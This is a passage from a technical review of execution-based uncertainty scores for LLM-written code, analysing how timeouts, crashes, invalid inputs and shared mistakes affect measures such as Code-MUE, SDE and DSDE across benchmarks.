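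*The Vendi Score* (2022) uses the same entropy to measure the variety of a dataset. It takes the exponential, which gives an effective number of different items, from 1 if all are alike to *N* if they have nothing in common. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) proves that if the items fall into groups with no similarity between them, the non-zero eigenvalues are the groups' shares of the items. The entropy therefore equals cluster entropy when programs in different clusters agree on no input.

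### Why no eigenvalue is negative

The entropy would be undefined if an eigenvalue were negative, because negative numbers have no real logarithm. Ren and colleagues state that no eigenvalue is negative, and their rules for comparing outcomes guarantee this.

On any one input, the rules group programs that return the same value or raise the same type of exception, and put each program that times out or does not parse in a group by itself. On input 3 of the example, P1 and P2 return 0, P3 and P4 raise a ValueError, and P5 raises an IndexError, so they form three groups. If we list the programs group by group, the agreement matrix for that input has square blocks of ones along the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. A block for *m* programs has the eigenvalue *m* once and 0 for the rest, so the matrix has no negative eigenvalues.

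*W* is the average of these matrices over all inputs. For any weights *x*,

*x*ᵀ*Wx* = (1/*K*) Σₖ Σ_G (Σ *x*ᵢ)²,

where *G* runs over the groups on input *k* and the innermost sum adds up the weights of the programs in the group. The right-hand side is a sum of squares, so it can't be negative. If *W* had a negative eigenvalue, the matching weights would make the left-hand side negative.

Some plausible rules would fail this test. One is to count a timeout as agreement with every output, because the program might have returned any value. If one program returns 2, another times out and a third returns 3, the second agrees with both of the others, but they disagree with each other. With only this input, the eigenvalues of *W* are about 2.41, 1 and −0.41.

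Treating decimals as equal when they are close can cause the same problem, because 1.0 may be close enough to 1.1, and 1.1 to 1.2, but not 1.0 to 1.2. Jiang and colleagues avoid this by rounding decimals to six places and then checking whether they are exactly equal.

Putting all timeouts into one group would also keep the eigenvalues non-negative, so that requirement doesn't determine whether two timeouts should count as agreeing. It only rules out treating a timeout as a wildcard.

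### The score for the five programs

The agreement matrix for the five-program example is:

| | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| P2 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| P3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| P4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| P5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |

P4 and P5, for example, both return 6 on input 1, and both return 4 on input 2. They raise different exceptions on input 3, and their timeouts on input 4 don't count as agreement, so they agree on two of the four inputs.

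This matrix gives the score of 0.64 reported earlier. By the measure in *The Vendi Score*, the five programs count as about 2.8 distinct programs.

If matching timeouts counted as agreement, P4 and P5 would agree on three inputs instead of two. The eigenvalues would be about 0.61, 0.28, 0.09, 0.02 and 0, and the score would fall to 0.59. The rule makes little difference here because only one pair of programs times out on the same input.

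### Programs that do not parse

Ren and colleagues say that a program with a syntax error has "null semantic value" and leave it isolated in the matrix. Jiang and colleagues remove such programs before comparing the rest. A third option is to put them all into one cluster, since they all fail in the same way.

Suppose that four of ten programs do not parse and the other six agree on every input. With the same normalised entropy, the three rules give very different scores:

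| Rule for programs that do not parse | Score |
|---|---|
| Each is on its own | 0.53 |
| All form one cluster | 0.29 |
| Remove them | 0 |

Removing the four programs makes sense for Jiang and colleagues' purpose, because a program that can't run is never the right choice. But any such filter hides failures, which is a problem when measuring uncertainty.

Isolation has the opposite problem, because it counts the four programs as four different interpretations of the task. All four may have failed to parse for the same reason, such as a length limit that cut off the model's output. If all ten programs were cut off, Code-MUE would give the maximum score of 1, although the programs might be nearly identical up to that point. The score would still be a useful warning, since none of the programs works, but it would be a poor measure of how well the model understood the task.

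Ren and colleagues' explanation is not entirely consistent. They defend the rule for timeouts by contrasting timeouts with syntax errors, which they say "can be statically grouped", but their method never groups syntax errors.

### A correct program that is too slow

The timeout rule decides the result on HumanEval/83, where the task is to count the *n*-digit positive integers that start or end with 1. A simple formula gives the answer, 18 × 10ⁿ⁻² for *n* ≥ 2, but the model in Ren and colleagues' case study wrote a loop that checks every *n*-digit number. The loop is correct, but the number of integers it has to check grows from 900 for *n* = 3 to nine billion for *n* = 10.

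If a computer checks ten million numbers a second, the loop takes about 1 second for *n* = 7, 9 seconds for *n* = 8 and 90 seconds for *n* = 9. A 5-second limit would stop it at 8 digits and a 60-second limit at 9.

Ren and colleagues report that the programs all timed out and that the uncertainty was high, even though the programs were textually similar and logically correct. The effect is easy to calculate for 100 programs that behave identically, except that they all time out on some of the 20 inputs:

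| Inputs on which every program times out | Code-MUE score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 1 |

If matching timeouts counted as agreement, the score would be 0 in every row. SDE and DSDE, from He et al., would also be 0 if they label all timeouts as the same error, because the programs would then form a single cluster.

The boundary inputs can make this worse. The constant sys.maxsize is a positive integer, so the task allows it as a value of *n*. But the answer would have about nine quintillion digits, so even the formula could not produce it in five seconds. A hundred copies of the ideal program would then score 0.09 instead of 0, unless Code-MUE discards this input as invalid.

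Ren and colleagues defend the high score as a "fail-safe". They argue that code that can't finish within a reasonable time is as unreliable as code the model is unsure about, so a user should get a warning in both cases. This is persuasive if the program has to handle large inputs. LiveCodeBench's reference tests have time limits, so a program that is too slow fails them, and a score that rises with timeouts may predict failures better there.

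But a slow program doesn't mean that the model was uncertain. If a hundred samples contain the same loop, the model is about as sure of its approach as it can be. Ren and colleagues themselves interpret high uncertainty as a sign that the model is "oscillating between multiple potential solutions", whereas these samples all take the same approach. Ravuri and Amarasinghe separate slowness from uncertainty, saying that their clustering method looks for correctness, not efficiency, and isn't designed to catch programs that exceed the time limit.

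The two problems need different remedies. If the model is unsure what the task means, a clearer description may help. For a program that is correct but slow, Ravuri and Amarasinghe suggest asking the model for a faster version and accepting it only if it gives the same outputs and finishes in time. A developer can't tell which remedy to try from a high Code-MUE score, but could from a separate count of timeouts.

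Whether the warning for HumanEval/83 is a false alarm depends on how people will use the function. The loop works well for someone who needs only three-digit numbers.

### Does the limit change the results?

DSDE's AUROC for GPT-4o-mini on LiveCodeBench was 0.819 with a time limit of 0.1 seconds, 0.844 with 0.2 and 0.821 with 0.3. At every limit, fewer than 2% of the tasks had any timeouts, and He and colleagues conclude that the choice of limit has little effect.

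Timeouts probably did not cause the difference of about 0.025. Two percent of the 1,055 tasks is 21 tasks. GPT-4o-mini's first program passed on about 520 tasks and failed on about 535, so moving one task from one end of the uncertainty ranking to the other changes AUROC by at most about 0.002. To lower AUROC by 0.025, at least 13 of the 21 tasks would have to move all the way across the ranking in the wrong direction. That is possible but unlikely, since one timeout among a hundred runs usually changes DSDE by only about 0.01. A change that small matters mainly for tasks that score zero, because it can lift them above all the others tied at zero.

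Shortening the 0.2-second limit can only add timeouts and lengthening it can only remove them, yet both changes lowered AUROC by about the same amount. If timeouts were the cause, 0.2 seconds would have to be close to the best limit by coincidence.

Randomness in the probe inputs doesn't seem to explain the difference either. He and colleagues generated the inputs three times with different random seeds, using the same programs and the standard limit. DSDE's AUROC averaged 0.841, with a standard deviation of only 0.0005. But the main result of 0.844 is almost six standard deviations above that average, so results probably vary more between runs than three seeds can show.

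A more likely explanation is that the three limits were not tested on the same programs, though He and colleagues don't specify this. The figures for 0.2 seconds match the paper's main results exactly, so they probably come from the main experiment and the other two sets from separate runs. If new programs were sampled for those runs, both the clusters and the correctness of the first program would have changed. With this number of tasks, the standard error of an AUROC of 0.84 is about 0.012, so new samples could plausibly account for much of the difference. To isolate the effect of the limit, researchers could run one fixed set of programs with a long limit, record how long each run takes, and then apply any shorter limit to the same runs.

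DSDE did better than SDE at all three timeout limits, by 0.013 to 0.018, so that result doesn't depend on the choice of 0.2 seconds. But a difference of 0.02 between figures from separate runs is weak evidence that one setting is better than another.

The low rate of timeouts may also reflect small probe inputs more than fast programs. Ravuri and Amarasinghe removed 52 of their 219 LiveCodeBench tasks because the programs were too slow for the official tests, while He and colleagues report a timeout rate of under 2%. The two studies used different models, but the gap suggests that few of the probe inputs were large enough to expose slow programs. On small inputs, nearly all programs finish quickly or crash, so a limit of 0.1 seconds should give much the same outcomes as one of 0.3.

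## False alarms and missed errors

A false alarm is a high uncertainty score on a task that the model solves correctly, and a missed error is a low score on a task that it gets wrong. Failed runs contribute to both. A program may crash only because it was given an input it was never required to handle, which can lead to a false alarm. Ten programs with the same bug may all crash in the same way and so appear to agree, which can lead to a missed error.

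### Inputs that break the rules of the task

Most tasks restrict their inputs. A function that averages numbers needs at least one number, and a function that takes a class size needs one that isn't negative. Programmers call such a restriction a precondition. Task descriptions often leave preconditions unstated, and they rarely specify what a program should do with an input that breaks one. Raising an exception, returning None and returning a meaningless number are then all acceptable.

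*Disproving Program Equivalence with LLMs* (Allamanis and Yin, 2025) gives the example of two versions of an `isPrime` function. On a negative number, one raises an exception and the other returns `False`, yet both may be correct for every number the task allows.

Differences like this undermine the guarantee that comes with incoherence. The error is at least half the incoherence because two programs that disagree on an input can't both match the correct outcome. But an input that breaks a precondition has no correct outcome, so neither program is wrong and the bound has nothing to apply to. If a fraction *q* of the probe inputs are invalid, the measured incoherence is

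I = (1 − *q*) I_valid + *q* I_invalid,

and only I_valid sets a minimum for the error.

In LiveCodeBench's largest-digit task (3367), for example, one of the ten probe inputs contains a negative number, although the task allows only positive integers. Two programs raise a ValueError on that input and eight return a value, so two randomly drawn programs differ on it with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. The incoherence over all ten inputs is therefore 0.032. Applying the bound anyway would give an error of at least 1.6%, even though all ten programs handle positive integers correctly. The stricter functional incoherence is 0.32, which would wrongly imply that at least 16% of the programs have a bug.

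Valentin and colleagues assume in their definitions that every generated input belongs to the task's input set. Their claim of no false positives depends on this assumption, which a fuzzer can't guarantee if it mutates values without knowing the preconditions.

### How often invalid inputs matter

Allamanis and Yin built ProbeGen, a tool that searches for inputs on which two programs differ. A language model reads both programs, writes inputs, looks at the results and tries again. When ProbeGen finds a difference, it uses a second prompt to have a model judge whether the difference matters for the task. The instructions in this prompt are to ignore trivial differences in output and differences in how the programs handle errors on invalid inputs.

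Allamanis and Yin used ProbeGen to compare about 10,000 model-written programs with the reference solutions of LBPP, a set of Python problems. Of the programs that passed the benchmark's unit tests, 24% differed from the reference after a filter removed unimportant differences. Without the filter, the figure would have been 43%. Hypothesis, a tool that generates random inputs from type annotations alone, found a difference in 72% of the passing programs that it could run. (The 43% and 72% are calculated from the counts in Allamanis and Yin's results.) Some of these differences are real bugs that the unit tests missed, but Allamanis and Yin attribute many of those found by Hypothesis to missing preconditions.

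These differences arose when two programs returned different values, or when one returned a value and the other crashed. The type of exception did not matter, because ProbeGen treats all exceptions as equal.

Invalid inputs can cancel the benefit of comparing programs by their behaviour. When Allamanis and Yin filtered out invalid inputs, grouped the programs by behaviour and chose from the largest cluster, pass@1 rose from 40.6% to 44.6%. Without the filter, it stayed at 40.6%, as it did with inputs from the Hypothesis testing library.

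The filter makes mistakes too. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the differences it had kept and judged 77% important. It had trouble with preconditions that are hard to verify, such as a limit on the number of cycles in a graph. The two researchers also disagreed in some cases. In one task, the programs had to count occurrences of a word regardless of capitals, and the programs' results differed only for the Greek letter sigma, which has two lower-case forms. That hardly matters in a student exercise, but it could be a bug in software for Greek users.

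### Separating two kinds of crash

In He and colleagues' LiveCodeBench experiments, between 10% and 15% of the fuzzed inputs crashed every program. Subtracting them from the overall crash rate leaves the crashes that do separate one candidate from another:

| Model | Runs that crash | Inputs that crash every program | Remaining crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.9% | 9.9% | 11.0 points |
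| GPT-4o-mini | 21.3% | 10.2% | 11.1 points |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 26.9% | 14.9% | 12.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.1% | 13.7% | 6.4 points |

The last column is calculated from He and colleagues' table, and they do not report it themselves. When an input crashes every program, every run on that input is a crash, so if 9.9% of inputs are such inputs, they account for 9.9% of the runs.

GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude Opus 4.5 have nearly the same overall crash rate, although GPT-3.5-Turbo's first program passed all tests on 31% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.5's did so on 83%. The overall crash rate is therefore a poor measure of how well a model codes. Crashes that distinguish candidate programs from one another fit the pass rates better, at 11 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 6 for Claude Opus 4.5.

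Even this split doesn't reliably separate bad inputs from bad programs. An input that crashes every program may be valid if all the programs share a bug. Conversely, the two crashes on task 3367 count as remaining crashes, although the programs are correct.

The share of inputs that crash all ten programs also depends on the model. It is higher for Claude Opus 4.5 than for GPT-3.5-Turbo, perhaps because Claude's programs are more alike. When the programs vary more, at least one is more likely to return something for an invalid input.

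Code coverage doesn't depend on whether an input is valid. For example, a line that rejects negative numbers counts as covered once a negative number reaches it. He and colleagues also report that about 95% of the inputs for a task were distinct, and that they reached more than 91% of the lines of code and 87% of the branches, but these figures don't show whether the inputs were valid.

### Several right answers, random numbers and missing libraries

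False alarms can also occur on valid inputs. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (Dai, Liang and colleagues, 2025) discusses a task in which a program must replace each question mark in a string with a letter, so that the result contains the letters of a target word in order. For the string "??" and the target "a", there are 51 correct answers, because any pair of lower-case letters that includes an "a" is valid, such as "aa" or "ab". Ten correct programs could therefore return ten different answers and give the maximum cluster entropy.

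When a task allows more than one correct answer, a crash on valid input is better evidence of an error than a difference in outputs. A crash is wrong unless the task asks for an exception. SDE's default costs treat the two cases alike.

*Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* excludes tasks with more than one correct behaviour, as do the main figures of Ravuri and Amarasinghe. If correct outputs can differ only in the order of a list, sorting the lists before comparing them would solve the problem, but sorting in every task would hide mistakes in tasks about sorting.

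Randomness can make two runs of the same program disagree on the same input. BigCodeBench includes tasks with random operations, and a program that shuffles a list may not return the same order twice. Running each program twice on each input and comparing the outputs can detect this. Code-MUE's score can't show the problem because the method sets every program's agreement with itself to 1.

The sandbox can also cause failures. A correct program still raises a ModuleNotFoundError on every input if it imports a library missing from the sandbox. This can happen with BigCodeBench, whose tasks draw on 139 libraries. Suppose four of ten correct programs use a missing library and the other six don't. The two clusters then differ on every input, which gives an SDE of 0.24 and, if the user sees one of the four, a DSDE of 0.60. The LiveCodeBench task about squares of distinct elements had the same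 two scores, but there the four programs were wrong.

When programs crash because a library is missing, installing the library and running them again would show whether the code itself is wrong. If the library doesn't exist because the model made up its name, the crash signals a real error in the code.

### Better inputs and looser comparisons

The most direct way to reduce false alarms is to generate fewer invalid inputs. ProbeGen checks its inputs against the function's type annotations, which keeps text out of a function that expects a number. But a type such as "integer" still allows a negative class size, and many differences remained when Hypothesis generated inputs from types alone.

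Boundary values tend to reveal careless code, but many tasks forbid them. The model-written half of Ren and colleagues' probes has an advantage here, because a language model can read the task description and infer preconditions that no annotation contains. But if the model misunderstands the task, its inputs may avoid the cases where the misunderstanding matters.

In their main experiments, He and colleagues start from the benchmark's own test inputs and mutate them. These starting inputs, called seeds, are mostly valid, but outside a benchmark they often don't exist. He and colleagues therefore also tested a version without them. It infers the types from annotations, parameter names and hints in the prompt, and then generates random values of those types. AUROC fell on every benchmark:

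| Benchmark | SDE with seeds | SDE without | DSDE with seeds | DSDE without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 0.751 | 0.712 | 0.752 | 0.711 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.826 | 0.786 | 0.844 | 0.787 |
| HumanEval-X, Python | 0.751 | 0.705 | 0.757 | 0.704 |
| HumanEval-X, Java | 0.748 | 0.725 | 0.745 | 0.731 |
| HumanEval-X, C++ | 0.796 | 0.709 | 0.804 | 0.723 |

The largest loss was 0.087, for SDE on C++. He and colleagues call the losses small, and all the scores stay well above chance. But the scores without seeds are the better guide to performance on new code that has no tests. DSDE's lead over SDE on LiveCodeBench also shrank from 0.018 to 0.001.

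Why the scores fell is unclear. Random inputs may break more preconditions, or they may be valid but too simple to expose bugs. Reporting the crash rates for these inputs separately would help distinguish the two explanations.

Another remedy is to change how the programs' outputs are compared. For BigCodeBench, He and colleagues replaced exact matching with predicates, conditions from the specification that an output should satisfy. In the task with the question marks, the predicates might require the result to have the right length, keep the given letters and contain the target in order. Both "aa" and "ab" meet these conditions, so both programs would go into the same group. DSDE reached an AUROC of 0.668 this way, but He and colleagues don't report an AUROC for exact matching on the same tasks.

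Predicates can reduce false alarms but cause missed errors. Dai and colleagues had GPT-4o write a condition that correct outputs for the question-mark task must satisfy. In 73% of attempts, the condition did not fully check the case where no solution exists. This incomplete condition accepted both a correct program and the most common wrong one, which sometimes reports no solution when one exists, so grouping programs by it would put the two together.

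Grouping by predicates also discards useful information. If ten programs all violate the same condition, they form one group and the uncertainty is zero, even though the violation suggests that all ten are wrong.

Dai and colleagues handle problems with several right answers by asking the model for a separate program that lists every valid answer. Each input then has only one correct list, ignoring order, and an ordinary candidate program passes if its answer is on the list. This can work only when the list is short enough to produce.

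### Programs that agree on a mistake

Conversely, the uncertainty score can be low for wrong code when all the samples make the same mistake. Ren and colleagues found this on HumanEval/163, which asks for the even digits between two numbers. DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B consistently wrote programs that return even integers instead, including numbers such as 10 and 12 that aren't digits. None of the samples passed the tests, yet the uncertainty score was only 0.0485 on a scale from 0 to 1.

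Code-MUE's formula gives that score when 96 of 100 programs agree on every input and each of the other four agrees with no other program. Other patterns could produce the same score, but it is consistent with nearly all the samples sharing one misreading and a few being faulty in some other way, such as failing to parse.

The prompt's example runs from 2 to 8, where even digits and even integers are the same. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model was trained on far more code for finding even integers in a range than for finding even digits. If so, the score correctly measured the model's confidence in a wrong interpretation of the task.

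Adding probe inputs helps only when the programs differ somewhere that the existing inputs miss, so it can't reveal a mistake that every program makes. Ren et al. found that going from 4 to 20 inputs raised AUROC from 0.681 to 0.782. He et al. went from 10 to 1,000 inputs on a set of 50 tasks and saw no clear improvement. These results suggest that the first few inputs expose most of the differences that the generator can find, and that many of the remaining errors are shared.

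### When every program fails

Shared failures are a special case of shared mistakes, and the scoring rules handle them very differently. The table gives the scores for ten programs that behave the same way on every input, assuming that SDE and DSDE treat all timeouts as the same error.

| Behaviour of the ten programs | Runs that fail | SDE | DSDE | Code-MUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All return the same value | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
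| All raise the same exception | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All time out | 100% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Five raise a ValueError, five a TypeError | 100% | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Five return 1, five return 2 | 0% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The first two rows have the same scores, although one model wrote ten working programs and the other wrote ten that never return anything. When all the programs time out, the scores are at opposite extremes. Neither is obviously wrong, because the programs behave alike and also all fail to produce an answer, but a single number has to represent both agreement and failure.

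In the last two rows, SDE and DSDE are lower when all the programs crash than when they all return a value. This follows from counting two different errors as 0.8. That may be defensible for a measure of disagreement, but a user who treats the score as a warning would get a weaker warning for the worse set of programs.

Reporting the failure rate beside the disagreement score would separate these cases at no extra cost, because the runs have already taken place.

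A failure rate of 100% is a clear warning, but a moderate one is harder to interpret. Between 10% and 15% of He and colleagues' inputs crashed every program, so a failure rate of 10% may be due more to the inputs than to the model. It would be more informative to report the share of inputs on which every program fails separately from the share of failed runs on the other inputs. Many task descriptions include an example input, which is almost certainly valid. If every program crashes on that input, a fault in the programs or the sandbox is much more likely than a bad input.

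*Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* combines agreement with a measure of success in this way, though it relies on example tests with expected outputs. Its score is

S = α λ − (1 − α) *u*,

where λ is the share of programs that pass the example tests, after some attempts at repair, and *u* is the entropy of the passing programs, scaled to run from 0 to 1. In the experiments, α was 0.5 and the system accepted an answer if S was at least 0.3. If five of ten programs pass and agree completely, S is only 0.25 and the system rejects the answer. Perfect agreement among the survivors thus can't make up for the failure of the other half.

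### Confidence in wrong programs

Rathnasuriya and Yang, whose 17 signals predicted failure only weakly, also examined how often their four small models gave high probabilities to the tokens of code that failed. They used BigCodeBench and versions of HumanEval and MBPP with stricter tests.

On the stricter HumanEval, the average token probability was between 0.93 and 0.96 for failing programs and only about 0.01 higher for passing ones. On BigCodeBench, two models gave failing programs a higher average probability than passing ones. CodeLlama's average was 0.956 for failing programs and 0.943 for passing ones. Accepting only the 10% of its programs with the highest averages would have left no correct programs, although 6.5% of the whole set were correct.

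Rathnasuriya and Yang link this mismatch to how developers train and test the models. Training rewards a model for predicting the next token, not for predicting whether the finished program works. Standard benchmarks count passes and failures but give no credit for declining to answer. Further training to follow instructions can raise a model's confidence without making it a better indicator of whether the program works. For OpenCoder, this training raised the average token probability of failing programs from 0.87 to 0.92 but did not clearly improve how well that probability separated them from passing ones.

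None of the usual remedies worked reliably. Calibration brought the probabilities closer to the actual pass rates, but the results were hardly better than giving every program the same probability. Prompting the models to answer "I don't know" unless they were more than 95% confident didn't reliably stop them from writing wrong code. In one case, the task was to check whether a number is a difference of two squares, and OpenCoder wrote a program that checks for a sum.

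Repeated sampling helped up to a point. With 50 samples for each of the 378 MBPP tasks, CodeLlama produced no correct program for about 90 tasks, and the other three models produced none for between 45 and 57. The models solved most tasks either reliably or not at all.

These results don't show that execution-based scores fail in the same way, because Rathnasuriya and Yang didn't compare the programs' behaviour on shared inputs. Fifty wrong programs may all behave differently, and then cluster entropy would be high and the warning correct. To judge scores based on agreement, we would need to know how many of the unsolved tasks had one dominant wrong behaviour.

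### Sampling from several models

*Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* reports how often wrong programs behave the same way for two other small models. The study took six programs for each easy LiveCodeBench problem and looked at the problems where at least three were wrong. At least five programs shared the same wrong behaviour on 31% of these problems for GLM4-9B and 49% for Qwen3-8B. The figure fell to 6% when three of the six programs came from each model.

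Part of this drop is automatic, because with only three programs from each model, a cluster of five wrong programs requires both models to make the same mistake. Large clusters of correct programs also become rarer if only one of the models can solve the problem. The 6% therefore shows that the two models seldom share a mistake, but not that mixing them gives a better score overall.

The method that the paper proposes, Ensemble Semantic Entropy, computes the cluster entropy of the mixed samples, giving each model the same weight. This entropy is the sum of two parts:

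H_ensemble = average entropy within each model + disagreement between models.

The second part is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how differently the models spread their programs over the clusters. For two models, it is 0 if the spread is identical and ln 2 ≈ 0.69 if they share no clusters. On the counting task where three programs from Qwen3-8B agreed on a wrong answer, GLM4-9B made a different mistake. If each model always repeats its own mistake, the first part is 0 but the total is 0.69.

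To test the method, the researchers sampled 12 programs per LiveCodeBench problem, either all from one model or six from each of two. They then correlated the entropy with the average share of tests that the programs passed, so a value closer to −1 is better. These are the results for the version that needs no token probabilities:

| Model | Alone | Partner | Partner alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
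| Qwen3-8B | −0.674 | GLM4-9B | −0.737 | −0.740 |
| gpt-oss-20B | −0.596 | Qwen3-Coder-30B | −0.668 | −0.712 |
| Qwen3-14B | −0.686 | Qwen3-8B | −0.674 | −0.704 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | −0.668 | Qwen3-8B | −0.674 | −0.699 |
| gpt-oss-120B | −0.669 | gpt-oss-20B | −0.596 | −0.675 |
| Qwen3-Coder-485B | −0.630 | gpt-oss-120B | −0.669 | −0.664 |

The paper compares each pair with the first model in it and finds an improvement in every case. The gains are smaller when each pair is compared with its better model. Adding GLM4-9B to Qwen3-8B improved the score by 0.066 over Qwen3-8B alone, but the pair was only slightly better than GLM4-9B alone. The pair of the two largest models did slightly worse than gpt-oss-120B alone. Mixing models also changes the programs whose correctness is being predicted from entropy, so the scores for pairs and single models aren't strictly comparable.

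The ensemble helped more when the system had to decide which answers to accept. Using single-model entropy, with a threshold that let through at most 5% of the wrong answers, the system accepted 40% of the correct answers for Qwen3-8B, 18% for Qwen3-Coder-30B and 41% for gpt-oss-20B. Using the ensemble, it accepted 72%, 49% and 60%.

The single-model results also hint at shared mistakes. When the limit on wrong answers accepted rose from 5% to 10%, the share of correct answers accepted almost exactly doubled for Qwen3-Coder-30B, from 18% to 36%, and for gpt-oss-20B, from 41% to 81%. This would happen if many tasks, both right and wrong, tied at the lowest score and the calculation accepted a random fraction of them. In that case, more than 10% of the wrong answers probably had an entropy of zero, and no threshold could have separated them from the correct answers with the same score.

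A second model can expose a mistake only if it doesn't make the same one. *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair* (2025) reports that different models often produce the same wrong program, which it calls the "popularity trap". If a mistake comes from a pattern common in public code, as Ren and colleagues suggest for the even digits, other models have probably learned that pattern too.

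Dai and colleagues try to keep programs from sharing the same mistakes by changing the task instead of the model. In the question-mark task, 7% of GPT-4o's programs were correct and 23% shared one wrong behaviour, so the largest cluster was wrong. Their tool also has the model write programs that solve the problem in reverse. These take a string with question marks and a completed version, and list the targets that fit. The tool then checks whether the two kinds of program are consistent. A bug in one is unlikely to have an exact counterpart in the other, because the two usually need different algorithms.

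On LiveCodeBench and another set of competition problems, the selected program was 16% more likely to be correct with this method than with methods such as model-written tests. In the question-mark task, the tool picked the correct program even though its share was only 7%. However, a language model writes the reversed task from the original description, so a misreading of that description could affect both versions.

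## How well the scores predict correctness across benchmarks

An AUROC of 0.84 means little unless we know what the score was predicting. In the LiveCodeBench task about numbers such as 326, the first program, which was shown to the user, was wrong but passed two-thirds of the tests, and six of the other nine samples passed all of them. This task counts as a failure if the target is whether the first program passes, as 0.67 if the target is the share of tests passed, and as a success if the target is whether any sample passes. Under the last target, a high uncertainty score would be a false alarm.

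Researchers also choose a measure, the baselines to beat and the source of the probe inputs. The main studies differ on nearly all of these:

| Study | What the score has to predict | Source of inputs | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Whether the first of 10 samples passes; its share of tests passed | Mutated benchmark tests | AUROC, correlation |
| Ren and colleagues | Whether any of 100 samples passes; "pass@1" | Boundary values and model-written inputs | AUROC, correlation |
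| Bouchard and colleagues | Whether one greedy program passes | None, as no code runs | AUROC |
| *Code Is More Than Text* | Whether one greedy program passes | Model-written tests | AUROC |
| Valentin and colleagues | Average error of 10 samples | Mutated benchmark tests | Detection rate, correlation |

### SDE and DSDE on LiveCodeBench

He and colleagues compared their scores with three baselines: DiffTrust, semantic entropy over LLM-judged clusters, and HonestCoder, which compares the samples' embeddings, data flow and short sequences of code. These are the AUROCs for predicting whether the first program fails:

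| Model | Pass rate | DSDE | SDE | HonestCoder | Semantic entropy | DiffTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 31% | 0.844 | 0.827 | 0.646 | 0.605 | 0.669 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49% | 0.844 | 0.826 | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.534 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 61% | 0.808 | 0.794 | 0.668 | 0.639 | 0.688 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83% | 0.825 | 0.818 | 0.739 | 0.687 | 0.606 |

DSDE ranks first and SDE second for every model. The order is the same for the share of tests passed, where DSDE's correlation ranges from −0.53 to −0.62 and no baseline's is stronger than −0.42. DSDE's lead over SDE is consistent with the choice of targets, since DSDE and the targets both concern only the first program. He and colleagues did not test a target that describes the whole task, such as the share of all ten samples that pass, and SDE might do as well as DSDE or better on such a target.

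The rows for GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini are suspiciously alike. HonestCoder has the same AUROC for both models, overall and on the easy, medium and hard tasks separately. DSDE's AUROC is 0.8442 for both. Yet one model solved 31% of the tasks and the other 49%, and chance alone would normally make two AUROCs differ by 0.01 or 0.02. The HonestCoder entries could be a copying error. The other matches suggest that much of the data behind the two rows may be the same, although DiffTrust's results differ. Until someone explains the matches, it is safer to count the table as evidence from three models.

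DiffTrust's weak results also call for some caution. Valentin and colleagues define incoherence by drawing two programs at random, but He and colleagues list DiffTrust among the methods that compare the leading behaviour with the alternatives. If the baseline followed He and colleagues' description, it wasn't quite the published method.

### Easy and hard tasks in one pool

LiveCodeBench labels its tasks easy, medium or hard, and DSDE's AUROC changes when each group is scored separately:

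| Model | All tasks | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.844 | 0.801 | 0.753 | 0.831 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.844 | 0.796 | 0.752 | 0.829 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 0.808 | 0.730 | 0.762 | 0.737 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.825 | 0.482 | 0.733 | 0.839 |

For three of the four models, AUROC is higher across all tasks than within any single difficulty group. It can be higher because AUROC compares pairs of tasks, and many pairs in the full set consist of a hard task that the model failed and an easy one that it solved. A score can order these pairs correctly just by rising with difficulty, which helps less within a group of similarly hard tasks. A developer whose tasks are all about equally hard can therefore expect an AUROC closer to those for single groups.

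Failure is partly predictable before the model writes any code. Rathnasuriya and Yang computed six scores from the model's processing of the prompt alone. Most predicted failure with an AUROC between 0.52 and 0.62, but one reached 0.70 for CodeLlama on HumanEval with stricter tests. Comparing an execution-based score with one of these scores, or with the task's difficulty label, would show how much of its AUROC comes from recognising hard tasks.

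### Claude Opus 4.5 on easy tasks

The AUROC of 0.482 for Claude Opus 4.5 is no better than chance. He et al. attribute this to extreme class imbalance. The model solved 95.34% of the easy tasks, and since about a third of the 1,055 tasks are easy, it failed on only about 16. The AUROC therefore depends on where those few failures rank, and its standard error is about 0.07.

But imbalance makes AUROC noisier without systematically lowering it. If the true value were 0.73, as on the medium tasks, a result of 0.48 would be more than three standard errors too low. None of the baselines beat chance on these tasks either, with AUROCs between 0.42 and 0.47. When a strong model does fail an easy task, all its samples probably make the same mistake. SDE and DSDE would then be zero for the failures as well as for most of the successes. This would fit the low detection rate that Valentin and colleagues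 found for Claude 4 Opus. Checking the clusters already recorded for the 16 or so failures would settle whether this explanation is right.

Class imbalance also affects how reliable a score's warnings are, even when the score ranks programs equally well. Suppose a threshold flags three-quarters of the incorrect programs and a quarter of the correct ones, which is typical for an AUROC of about 0.83. If a model solves 31% of its tasks, 87% of the flagged programs are wrong, compared with only 39% for a model that solves 83%.

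### Other benchmarks, languages and temperatures

He and colleagues ran most of their further tests on GPT-4o-mini, at temperature 0.6 unless noted:

| Setting | Tasks | SDE | DSDE |
|---|---|---|---|
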